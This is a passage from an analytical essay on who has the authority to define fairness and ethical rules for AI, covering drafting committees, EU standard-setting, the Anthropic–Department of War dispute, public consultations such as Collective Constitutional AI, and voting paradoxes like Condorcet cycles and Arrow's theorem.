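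Part of the disagreement is about words, and a drafter can reduce that part by using both terms. For example, the UK Supreme Court ruled in April 2025 that "sex" in the Equality Act means biological sex, but the Act separately protects people from discrimination over gender reassignment. An AI regulator could require developers to test for both kinds of discrimination. Testing for both wouldn't satisfy people who reject the idea of gender identity, or those who want the law to treat transgender women as women for every purpose, but it would let both groups read the same test results.

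### Whether it matters who writes the rules

A single delegate can change a definition, as Hansa Mehta of India did when the UN was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A draft of Article 1 began "All men are born free and equal". Mehta objected that governments might take "men" literally, and the final text says "All human beings". Her male colleagues may have thought that "men" included women, but she had more reason to notice that others might not.

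Local government provides better evidence. India reserves a third of village council leaderships for women and chooses the villages at random, so Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo could compare 265 councils almost as in an experiment. "Women as Policy Makers" (2004) reports that female leaders invested more in what local women had asked for, such as drinking water. In the United States, Fernando Ferreira and Joseph Gyourko (2014) compared cities where a woman had narrowly won the race for mayor with cities where a man had, and found that the mayor's gender had no effect on spending or crime. American mayors may have less freedom to set priorities, or American men and women may differ less in what they want from a city.

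Evidence from judges bears more directly on definitions, because judges decide what counts as discrimination. Christina Boyd, Lee Epstein and Andrew Martin (2010) compared similar male and female judges on US appeals courts in 13 areas of law. They found a consistent difference only in sex discrimination cases, where men were about 10 percentage points less likely to rule for the person alleging discrimination. Men ruled for that person more often when a woman sat on their panel. So a woman's presence may change how her colleagues interpret a rule, at least where her experience is relevant.

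The political theorist Jane Mansbridge argued in 1999 that a representative's sex might matter most on new issues. Representatives of either sex can follow voters' views once those are clear, but until then they rely more on their own experience to see what is at stake. Voters have not yet formed clear views on companion AI, which strengthens the case for having older people on the committee that decides what an AI may say to them, and for consulting teenagers before the draft is finished.

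However, giving a group a seat doesn't settle what the group wants. Women have campaigned on both sides of the dispute over "sex" and "gender", so whoever appoints two women to a drafting committee can largely decide the outcome by choosing which two.

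## Who has the right to write the definition

Whoever appoints a drafting committee has power over the definition, but having that power doesn't give them the right to use it. A company or a ministry can decide what "fair" means for its chatbot without asking anyone. Authority to define a principle is the right to settle what it requires of other people, so that they have a reason to comply even if they would have chosen differently. Philosophers have proposed several tests of who has this right, and the tests favour different claimants.

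### Four tests of authority

One test is expertise. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that authorities are legitimate when they serve the people they direct. On this "service conception", a regulator has authority over a bank if the bank would treat its loan applicants better by following her rules than by working out fair treatment itself. Her authority can vary by subject and by person. Raz thought that an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety. By the same reasoning, engineers who understand a model better than any official may have little duty to obey officials on technical matters, unless everyone gains from following a single rule.

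David Estlund objected in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing better doesn't make anyone the boss. A dietitian may know exactly what the widow should eat, but she can't order her to eat it. Estlund added that people can reasonably disagree about who the moral experts are, so any list of them is open to objection. In later work, Raz answered part of this objection by excluding from authority any matter where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. Whether to keep talking to an imitation of one's husband is plausibly such a matter, but how a bank scores strangers is not.

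Members of an elected parliament can answer Estlund by saying that the voters made them the boss. Jeremy Waldron argued in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that majority voting respects people who will go on disagreeing, because it counts each person's view equally. But few people have ever agreed to be governed. David Hume compared citizens who supposedly consent by staying in their country to a man carried onto a ship asleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. A majority can also treat a minority badly. Dalits, for example, could lose every vote on how lending software may use their surnames.

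Elections also leave out people in other countries, such as a data labeller in Kenya who works for an American company. Some philosophers therefore hold that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Robert Goodin argues in "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007) that this principle is circular, because whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, which depends on who decides. Avoiding the circularity would require including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which for many questions means nearly everyone in the world.

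Being affected by a decision may also be too weak a reason to get a vote on it. Robert Nozick pointed out in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that if four men propose to a woman, her answer matters to all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. A more modest version of the principle gives affected people a hearing instead of a vote, which is roughly what the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child gave the children it consulted.

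In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper argued that political philosophers since Plato had wrongly asked who should rule, when they should have asked how to keep bad rulers from doing too much damage. By the same reasoning, a body has a better claim to write a definition of fair treatment if the people it harms can make it explain itself and correct its mistakes. But nobody can call such a definition mistaken without some other idea of fair treatment. A body may also be answerable to the wrong people, as when shareholders, but not the people being scored, can replace the board of a credit-scoring firm.

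### Legislatures and courts

Parliaments do best on consent and fairly well on accountability, because voters can remove politicians who write bad definitions. Their members seldom have much technical expertise. The EU's lawmakers required high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" and left others to decide what level is appropriate. Children and foreigners cannot vote, but lawmakers can invite them to give evidence.

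Judges are not accountable to voters, but they must hear both sides and publish their reasons, and a higher court can often correct them. In a 2006 essay against judicial review, Waldron argued that judges who disagree about rights also decide by majority vote, with far fewer voters. He assumed a society whose legislature works well and whose members mostly take rights seriously. His argument is much less convincing where most voters dislike a group, because the majority would then be judging its own treatment of that group.

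Courts also have to wait until somebody brings a case, and that person needs a right she can use against the company. According to Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, the EU Court of Justice has examined only four provisions of the EU Charter to decide whether individuals can rely on them directly. It accepted three, including the right to non-discrimination, and rejected workers' right to information and consultation. Dignity is not among the four, so the loan applicant can't be sure that a court would let her use the Charter's promise of dignity against a private bank.

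### International bodies

International organisations cover more of the people AI affects. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts are to report every year, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and others. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. It scheduled the Dialogue's first session for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

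The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Its members can tell governments how often a kind of system fails, but not what failure rate is acceptable. This rule keeps the experts from claiming authority over anyone, but it leaves someone else to write the definition.

Governments could write the definition together in the UN General Assembly, where they would in principle represent nearly everyone. But each state has one vote there, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has as much voting power as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Many delegates also represent governments that were not freely elected. A treaty like the Council of Europe's convention on AI is easier to defend on grounds of consent, because it binds only the states that ratify it.

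A government that dislikes an organisation's definitions can leave the organisation. The United States gave notice in July 2025 that it would withdraw from UNESCO on 31 December 2026. The State Department accused UNESCO of promoting divisive social and cultural causes and objected to its admission of Palestine. The United States had also left in 1984 and again in 2018, so it wasn't a member when UNESCO adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021.

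The threat of withdrawal makes UNESCO answerable to Washington, which has been paying about 8 percent of its budget, but it doesn't help a data labeller who thinks the recommendation is too weak. The withdrawal also doesn't change any company's legal duties, because the recommendation was always voluntary. Still, UNESCO has a weaker claim to have settled AI ethics for the world if the country with most of the leading AI developers is not a member.

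### The European standards committee

The European Union has delegated much of the work of defining ethical treatment to a little-known committee, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21). The committee belongs to two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, and its members are drafting the harmonised standards for high-risk AI, which are behind schedule.

Technical experts' claim to write the definition rests on expertise that few members of parliament have. In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue that a legal duty to manage risks remains a general principle until somebody breaks it down into tasks and checks that an auditor can repeat. AI makes this difficult because the same model can give different answers to the same input. They suggest counting a test as reproducible if its measurements stay stable, even when the outputs differ.

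It is hard to find out who sits on the committee because its code of conduct commits members to conceal each other's identity and affiliation unless they have consent. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, used online searches to identify 143 people who said they were involved. Corporations employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55 percent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. The European Commission conceded to the campaign group that industry still had a majority.

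A year later, the European Commission gave a different account to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It cited a questionnaire from within JTC 21, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of respondents. Neither figure is reliable, because people who advertise their committee work on LinkedIn may not be typical, the questionnaire covered only those who answered it, and the Commission admitted that it had no official statistics.

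Headcounts may also be a poor guide to influence. A company with branches in several countries can join the national standards body in each. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about people from seven countries who all made much the same point and had the same line manager. Groups representing consumers, trade unions, small businesses and the environment also take part, with EU funding. The trade unions' share averages €366,000 a year, which has to cover all their work on European standards, not just AI.

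JTC 21 is subject to outside checks. Commission officials attend its meetings without a vote, reviewed all its drafts in February 2025, and can refuse to endorse the results. They have already rejected an international standard on AI management because its idea of risk differed from the AI Act's. National governments and the European Parliament can object to a finished standard, and anyone can comment on a draft during a public enquiry. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration but suggested ways to make the process more open. These are real checks, but they work mainly through officials, and outsiders can't read the minutes to find out why the members chose a particular wording.

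The members may decide less than their critics fear. European standards bodies usually avoid hard normative questions, according to Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), who cite earlier work by Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the accuracy standard to cover how a company should choose, measure and document its results, but not how good those results must be.

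Their main example is software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. One app's makers claim 99.8 percent accuracy, but melanoma is so rare in the general population that software could score about as well by always answering "no cancer". Counting correct answers also treats a missed cancer as no worse than a false alarm. Somebody has to choose a better measure, weigh it against others, find suitable patients to test the software on, and decide what score is good enough. All four involve a judgement about which mistakes matter.

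There are good reasons for a general standard to leave the last choice open. Bisconti and Galisai point out that an error rate that is tolerable in software that filters social media posts would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis, and they want separate standards for each sector. The choice is also left open partly because of the committee's habits and membership. Lewis and colleagues report that standards bodies confine ethics and fundamental rights to non-binding technical reports. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that most participants come from the AI industry and don't usually consider such rights.

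If JTC 21 doesn't set a threshold, the company selling the software will, since most providers of high-risk systems may assess their own compliance. A credit-scoring firm could comply fully with the standard and still practise fairness hacking, which means choosing the measure that makes its system look fair. A regulator might challenge that choice later. Giving consumers and trade unions half the seats on the committee would change little if its members still declined to set a threshold.

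Karen Yeung and her co-author Shaw propose that where a standard attracts serious political disagreement, the Commission should take charge and issue "common specifications" instead, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The AI Act allows this, and the Commission is at least answerable to an elected parliament. However, the Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no such plans. In *From Technocracy to Democracy*, Unver would also involve citizens who aren't experts.

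### Experts on values

Professional ethicists could make the judgements that standards committees avoid, if there are experts on values just as there are experts on skin cancer. Peter Singer argued in "Moral Experts" (1972) that there are. He thought someone who is used to moral arguments and has time to collect the facts should reach better conclusions than someone without that experience and time. In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman published a test of one part of this idea. They gave professional philosophers and other people moral dilemmas in different orders, which shouldn't affect the answers. The order influenced the philosophers about as much as it influenced everyone else.

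That experiment measured quick reactions to puzzles, so it is weak evidence of what an ethicist could contribute over months on a committee. But it makes it harder for philosophers to claim that others should simply defer to them.

Other professions have a stronger claim, but a limited one. Unlike a doctor, an ethicist can't lose a licence for writing a bad guideline. A dermatologist can also tell a regulator how often her colleagues miss a melanoma. But she doesn't necessarily know how many healthy people should have a mole removed unnecessarily to save one life, and her patients have at least as good a claim to answer that.

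### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies usually know their own systems better than anyone else. If a developer warns that its model is unreliable on children's X-rays, hospitals would be foolish to ignore the warning, and Raz could call this a kind of authority. The developer has no comparable claim to decide how much privacy a patient deserves. But a company doesn't need authority over other people to decline to sell them something. In 2026, one company's refusal limited what a government could do with its product, and the two went to court.

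The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's AI model Claude in military operations in 2024, according to the court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic relaxed its terms for national security work but kept its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events from the appeals court's opinion. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to accept that term, and it refused on the 26th.

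President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026), no American company had received this penalty before. The designation bars military contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

The government's best argument is about consent. Congress and the courts settle what is lawful, and voters can replace the president, but nobody elected Anthropic. A commander can hardly stop mid-operation to ask whether a supplier approves. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

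Anthropic's defenders can reply that a seller who excludes two uses of one product isn't governing the army, which can buy from someone else. Anthropic's engineers also have relevant expertise, since they know how often Claude makes mistakes. And "lawful" is a weaker limit than it sounds. American agencies can buy people's location data from brokers without a warrant, and AI could let them analyse this data for millions of people at once. If a contract allows all lawful uses, the department's own lawyers interpret any unsettled law until somebody sues, which people rarely do over surveillance they don't know about.

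Each side's argument has a limit. If only a few companies can build the best models and all refuse the same uses, they will have made a policy that no voter chose. The government did more than stop buying from Anthropic. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, notes that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement but chose a rarely used security law. Neither side did much for the people autonomous weapons are most likely to kill, foreigners who can't vote in American elections or negotiate Anthropic's contracts. Even Anthropic's restriction on mass surveillance protected only Americans.

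The case went to two courts because Hegseth relied on two different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Law behind the designation | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court in California | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on defence procurement | Blocked the designation while the case continued |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Refused to pause the designation |
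| 27 August | Federal district court in California | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Set the designation aside |
| 25 September | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Upheld the designation by two votes to one |

A judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the official record behind the government's actions as "slim".

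The judges in Washington were more deferential. When they refused to pause the designation in April, they weighed a fairly contained financial loss to one company against the prospect of judges managing military supplies during a conflict, MeriTalk reported. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether the company met the law's definition of a supply-chain risk (Krumins, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

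At the May hearing, covered in Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas had also worried that Claude was unpredictable. That is a reason to be careful about relying on Claude, but equally a reason to keep it out of autonomous weapons.

The two final rulings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different laws and a government can have a real security concern and still want to punish a critic. Neither court decided whether Anthropic's restrictions were good.

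On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also argued that he had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

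Whatever the court does, Congress has a better claim than Hegseth or Anthropic to decide how far the government may use AI to watch Americans. Its members are elected, they can question both the generals and the engineers, and they have to defend the result in public. Until they pass a law, the limits depend partly on what a supplier and a department put in their contract.

### Promises to the White House

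Four days after the appeals ruling, President Trump and a group of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

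This is more specific than most AI principles because it specifies who is responsible and sets deadlines. But the auditors are due a month before the standards, so at first they may have little to check the companies against. Whoever writes those standards will also decide much of what the companies' promises require.

Earlier promises of this kind had mixed results. In 2023, Joe Biden's White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, and Jennifer Wang and colleagues later scored 16 companies on how well they had kept them. The average score was 53 percent overall, but only 17 percent for protecting models from theft. The scores may be too harsh because they relied on what companies had disclosed, and companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret. Even so, they suggest that companies can't be relied on to keep voluntary commitments, even ones made to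 a president.

The accord's claim to authority comes from the companies' agreement and the president's election. Congress didn't have to approve it, and a later president could drop it. The loan applicant isn't a party to it, so if a company breaks its word, she can only hope that the White House responds.

### What people in seven countries preferred

The public may have its own view of who should write the rules. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in seven countries. Each respondent compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals varied in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

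With all the answers combined, people favoured safety, governments and international rules. They chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. The preferences for governments and international rules were much smaller, at roughly 3 points each.

These gaps slightly understate how people felt, because in about 43 percent of the pairs both proposals were the same on any given feature, and those pairs reveal nothing about it. If s is the share of choices that went to the more popular option when the proposals did differ, then

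gap = 0.57 × (2s − 1)

A gap of 12 points means people chose safety about 61 percent of the time when they could. A gap of 3 points means they chose governments over firms, or international over national rules, only about 53 percent of the time. Some respondents weren't paying attention, which probably pulled all these figures towards 50 percent.

The combined results also hide differences between countries.

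| Country | Who should develop the rules | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Technology firms, by a small margin | International |
| China | Government | National |
| Germany | Government | International |
| India | No significant preference | International |
| South Africa | No significant preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Government | International |
| United States | Government | No clear preference |

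Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that Brazilians are more open to company rules because people turn to other bodies when the state is less able to govern complex technology. They link the Chinese and American results to those countries' lead in AI, which gives them less to gain from sharing control. Both explanations are reasonable, but seven countries are too few to test them.

They also conclude that current AI governance is "systematically misaligned" with what citizens want. That conclusion seems fair for safety, which people in every country preferred, though the result in China was not statistically significant. It is too strong for the question of who should write the rules, because a 53 percent preference is close to indifference and people rated even the less popular options above the scale's midpoint on average.

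Respondents favoured having governments rather than companies develop regulations for policing and war, but not for the workplace. Hegseth could cite this against Anthropic, but the survey didn't cover whether a supplier may refuse a customer. The preference for international rules was also strongest for war, and neither Hegseth nor Anthropic was proposing such rules.

A preference for government also means different things in different countries. Among the German and Chinese respondents who want "government authorities" to write the rules, only the Germans can vote those authorities out if they write them badly.

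## Asking the public, and combining the answers

The public cannot vote out the leaders of an AI company, but several companies have asked the public how their models should behave. How much democratic consent this gives them depends on whom they ask, who writes the questions and who can ignore the answers.

### Principles from a thousand Americans

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic already trained its models with Constitutional AI, a method that starts from a written list of principles, or "constitution". An AI grader decides which of two responses fits a principle better, and the chatbot learns to produce responses like the ones the grader picks. Anthropic's staff had written the existing constitution.

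In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) chose 1,002 adults to represent the US population by age, gender, income and geography. They couldn't do the same for race because of the survey company's tracking tools. They also included only people who already knew something about generative AI, because others had submitted off-topic statements during a pilot.

The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. According to Anthropic's own account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, CIP alone moderated the statements, using criteria the two organisations had agreed. Only 275 statements remained after the moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and ideas they considered technically infeasible,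 such as that the AI should report illegal activity. A chatbot couldn't do that in 2023, but an AI agent that sends emails can, so the statement would now raise a serious question.

Polis sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, one of them nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers then gave each statement a score:

score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

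Suppose 95 percent of the larger group and 40 percent of the smaller one agree with a statement. About three quarters of all participants agree with it, but it scores only 0.38. The cut-off was 0.723, which a statement reaches if about 85 percent of each group agrees. The researchers chose that cut-off because it gave the public's list 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's list had.

The public's list had 75 principles, compared with 58 in the company's, according to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023). About half the concepts in the two lists overlapped. The public's list had more about objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities. It had nothing on whether individual or collective interests should come first. Participants had proposed that AI put the common good before individual rights, and that it put individual liberty before collective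 welfare, but neither statement won enough support in both groups.

Anthropic trained one model on each list and kept everything else the same. Both models scored about 72 percent on a test of general knowledge and about 85 percent on school mathematics. People who compared them found them equally helpful. Judging by the harmlessness scores, raters preferred the model trained on the company's list about 53 percent of the time.

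The clearest difference was in a test for stereotypes, where the public's model showed less bias on all nine dimensions, including disability. The test includes questions that nobody could answer from the information given, and a biased model answers them with a stereotype. The public's emphasis on accessibility may explain part of the improvement. It may also be that a model trained to be impartial more often declines to guess. The public's model did decline more often to give political opinions.

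The exercise had a small effect on the product. Anthropic reports in *The Claude 3 Model Family* that it added one principle from the public's list, on disability, to the constitution of the models it released in March 2024. Judging the exercise by that one addition is a little unfair, because much of the public's list was already in the company's. But Anthropic could adopt as many or as few of the new principles as it liked, and the participants had no way to object.

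### Later consultations

OpenAI asked people about examples instead of principles. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each read 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their choices. All of them had to read English. OpenAI chose requests on matters where people might reasonably differ.

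OpenAI had an AI model rank the same responses according to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. People agreed with that model about 80 percent of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. The 80 percent figure may overstate how much people agree with the Spec because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the model had already learned from data on human preferences.

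OpenAI's staff then decided which changes to make. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), they clarified that models may write political content for a broad audience. But they refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people and put off allowing erotica for adults, although participants supported both. OpenAI had a good reason to hesitate over tailored political content, since someone who likes one persuasive message doesn't necessarily endorse a million of them, each aimed at a different voter. Yet the company never took its final proposals back to the participants, who might have accepted that argument if they had heard it.

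The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) has continued to consult people through its Global Dialogues. The *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. CIP chooses the topics and describes each sample as representative of the world. If every round had included all 70 countries, each round would have averaged only about a dozen people per country, so the results are better evidence about the world as a whole than about any one country.

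*When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* describes a round on AI agents in which nearly half the respondents wanted stricter rules for AI than for ordinary apps, and most held the builders primarily accountable. CIP's research director, Zarinah Agnew, reports that nearly one in five people consider a romantic relationship with an AI acceptable. Companies and governments don't have to use these answers.

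The largest recent survey is Anthropic's. The polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 or over in late 2025, and Anthropic (2026) published the results in June. Respondents chose their hopes for AI from a list of 17 and their fears from a list of 20, so unlike the 2023 participants, they couldn't propose ideas of their own. Seventy-one percent wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI. Only 15 percent trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. Twenty percent trusted the federal government, and 43 percent trusted independent experts.

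Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* reports that the company has also collected the views of nearly 81,000 Claude users. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) reports talks with scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic may learn a good deal from these people, but they don't represent the loan applicant, who may never have used Claude. They also can't amend Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes itself as "the final authority" on what Claude should be.

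*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that efforts to democratise alignment "do not seem to have been meaningfully adopted". One added principle and a few clarifications support that view. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that real collective control would extend to a system's objectives, infrastructure and design. For example, people have very little control over a bank's scoring system if they can vote on how politely it explains its refusals but not on whether the bank uses it.

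### When majorities go round in circles

A company that promised to obey the public would still need a way to combine many answers into one, and voting doesn't always do that.

Suppose a regulator consults three equally large groups about companion AI. All three value privacy (the company doesn't read conversations), safety (the company checks conversations for signs of self-harm) and access (the service is free and open to everyone), but they rank these goals differently.

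| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents of teenagers | Safety | Privacy | Access |
| Bereaved users | Privacy | Access | Safety |
| People who can't afford a therapist | Access | Safety | Privacy |

Parents and people who can't afford a therapist prefer safety to privacy, so safety beats privacy by two groups to one. Parents and the bereaved prefer privacy to access, so privacy beats access by the same margin. But the bereaved and people who can't afford a therapist prefer access to safety, so the majority's preferences form a circle. Whichever the regulator puts first, two thirds of the people would prefer another option.

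The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in 1785. They give power to whoever arranges the votes. If the regulator first holds a vote between safety and privacy, safety wins and then loses to access. If she wants privacy to win, she can start with access against safety and then put privacy against the winner. Even though each vote is fair, she can get any result she likes by saving her favourite for the last vote.

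Cycles don't always occur. If a large electorate ranked three options at random, a cycle would result about 9 percent of the time, and more often with more options. Real preferences aren't random, and scholars disagree about how common cycles are in practice. But a regulator can't rule one out in advance.

She might hope to find a better voting method. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow considered every method of combining individual rankings into a ranking for the group, and set five conditions:

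- The method works whatever rankings people have.
- It produces a complete ranking for the group, with no cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- There is no dictator, a person whose preferences always become the group's.

Arrow proved that no method can meet all five conditions if there are at least three options and at least two, but finitely many, voters. Majority voting between pairs of options breaks the second condition, as the example of the three groups shows.

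Giving points for each place in a ranking avoids cycles but breaks the fourth condition. Suppose five people each give two points to their first choice and one to their second. Three rank privacy first, safety second and access third, while the other two rank safety first, access second and privacy third. Safety wins with seven points to privacy's six. If the regulator drops access, privacy beats safety by three votes to two. Somebody who wants safety to win therefore has a reason to keep access on the ballot, even though nobody ranks it first.

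Arrow's theorem covers only methods that use rankings, so it doesn't make democracy pointless. Amartya Sen, among others, showed that we can get around it if we can also compare how much people gain or lose. That would help if the parents cared intensely about safety and the others hardly minded. But nobody can measure whether a widow's wish for privacy is stronger than a father's fear for his son.

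Participants in the 2023 exercise approved or rejected each statement separately instead of ranking them, so no cycle could appear. But this left the 75 principles without an order of priority, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left conflicts between principles to the model. If a teenager told the model a dangerous secret, the public's votes wouldn't determine whether privacy or safety came first.

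### Agreeing on the reasons but not the result

Voting on statements one at a time has another problem, which the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit called the discursive dilemma and analysed in "Aggregating Sets of Judgments" (2002). Suppose a panel of three must decide whether the product that imitates the widow's husband is acceptable. The panel's rules define a product as acceptable if its users truly consent to it and benefit from it. The lawyer thinks the widow consents but doubts that she benefits. The widower thinks she benefits but that nobody so recently bereaved can freely consent.

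| Panel member | Does she consent? | Does she benefit? | Is it acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lawyer | Yes | No | No |
| Widower | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member gives consistent answers, but the majority accepts both reasons and rejects what follows from them. List and Pettit proved that no method, including majority voting, can always give consistent and complete answers to connected questions like these if it accepts every consistent set of opinions, counts everyone equally and treats every question the same way.

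The panel can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the reasons, which would allow the company to sell the product, or only on the result, which would not. Voting on the reasons suits a regulator better, because she has to explain her decision and apply it to the next company. But she would have to tell the public that the product is acceptable when two of the three panel members think it isn't. The widower could also block the sale under her method by pretending to believe that the product does no good.

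Someone had also decided, before the panel voted, that "acceptable" required both consent and benefit. If the rules had required only one of the two, all three members would have approved the product without changing their minds about the widow. Public consultations don't settle definitions either. People can agree overwhelmingly that AI should be "truthful" but, as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found, mean different things by it.

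### Keeping what opposed groups accept

The Polis score is one way to address these problems. It keeps only statements that opposed groups both support, so it doesn't produce the complete ranking that Arrow required. It also makes contradictions less likely. If 85 percent of people think a product has its users' consent and 85 percent think it benefits them, at least 70 percent must think both, so a majority can't reject the conclusion that follows from the two.

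Keeping only the answers people agree on leaves out the questions that divide them. The result didn't cover how to weigh the individual against the group, but Anthropic's models still took a position on this whenever a user asked about an arranged marriage. Where the public has no agreed answer, the developer's existing choices determine what the model does, whether or not anyone agreed to those choices.

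*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the 2023 process involves "a kind of rule by the majority". This is only partly right, because the smaller opinion group could block a statement that most participants liked. But this veto protects only groups that Polis detects, and it detected two. Suppose Dalits make up 5 percent of each group, and everyone except them agrees that lending software may use surnames. The statement scores 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and passes easily. The veto can even harm Dalits, because a ban on caste discrimination would fail if most of the smaller group opposed it, however badly Dalits needed it.

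### Different behaviour for different communities

A developer could also stop looking for a single answer. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes three ways for a model to reflect diverse values. The model can present a range of reasonable responses, follow whichever perspective someone steers it towards, or match the distribution of opinions in the population.

Presenting a range of views works well for advice. The daughter deciding whether to leave her ageing parents for a job abroad can read several views and choose, though the developer still decides which views are reasonable. A range doesn't help a bank, which must either lend or refuse. Matching the distribution of views in the population would be worse. If 30 percent of people would refuse the loan applicant, a model that copied this distribution would refuse her at random three times in ten.

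Steering is the most practical of these for whole communities, and companies have begun to offer a limited form of it. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for Estonian students that uses local curricula and teaching methods. Localisation can change a model's language or tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts", and it can't override OpenAI's bans on uses such as mass surveillance. If a country's law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, the model must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why.

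These limits are sensible, but they leave the hard cases open. They would stop a Ghanaian version from giving a gay teenager false information about homosexuality, but they don't settle whether it should encourage him to accept himself, because that isn't a question of fact. And because OpenAI wrote the limits, a government that wants its own version has to accept the company's view of which differences are legitimate.

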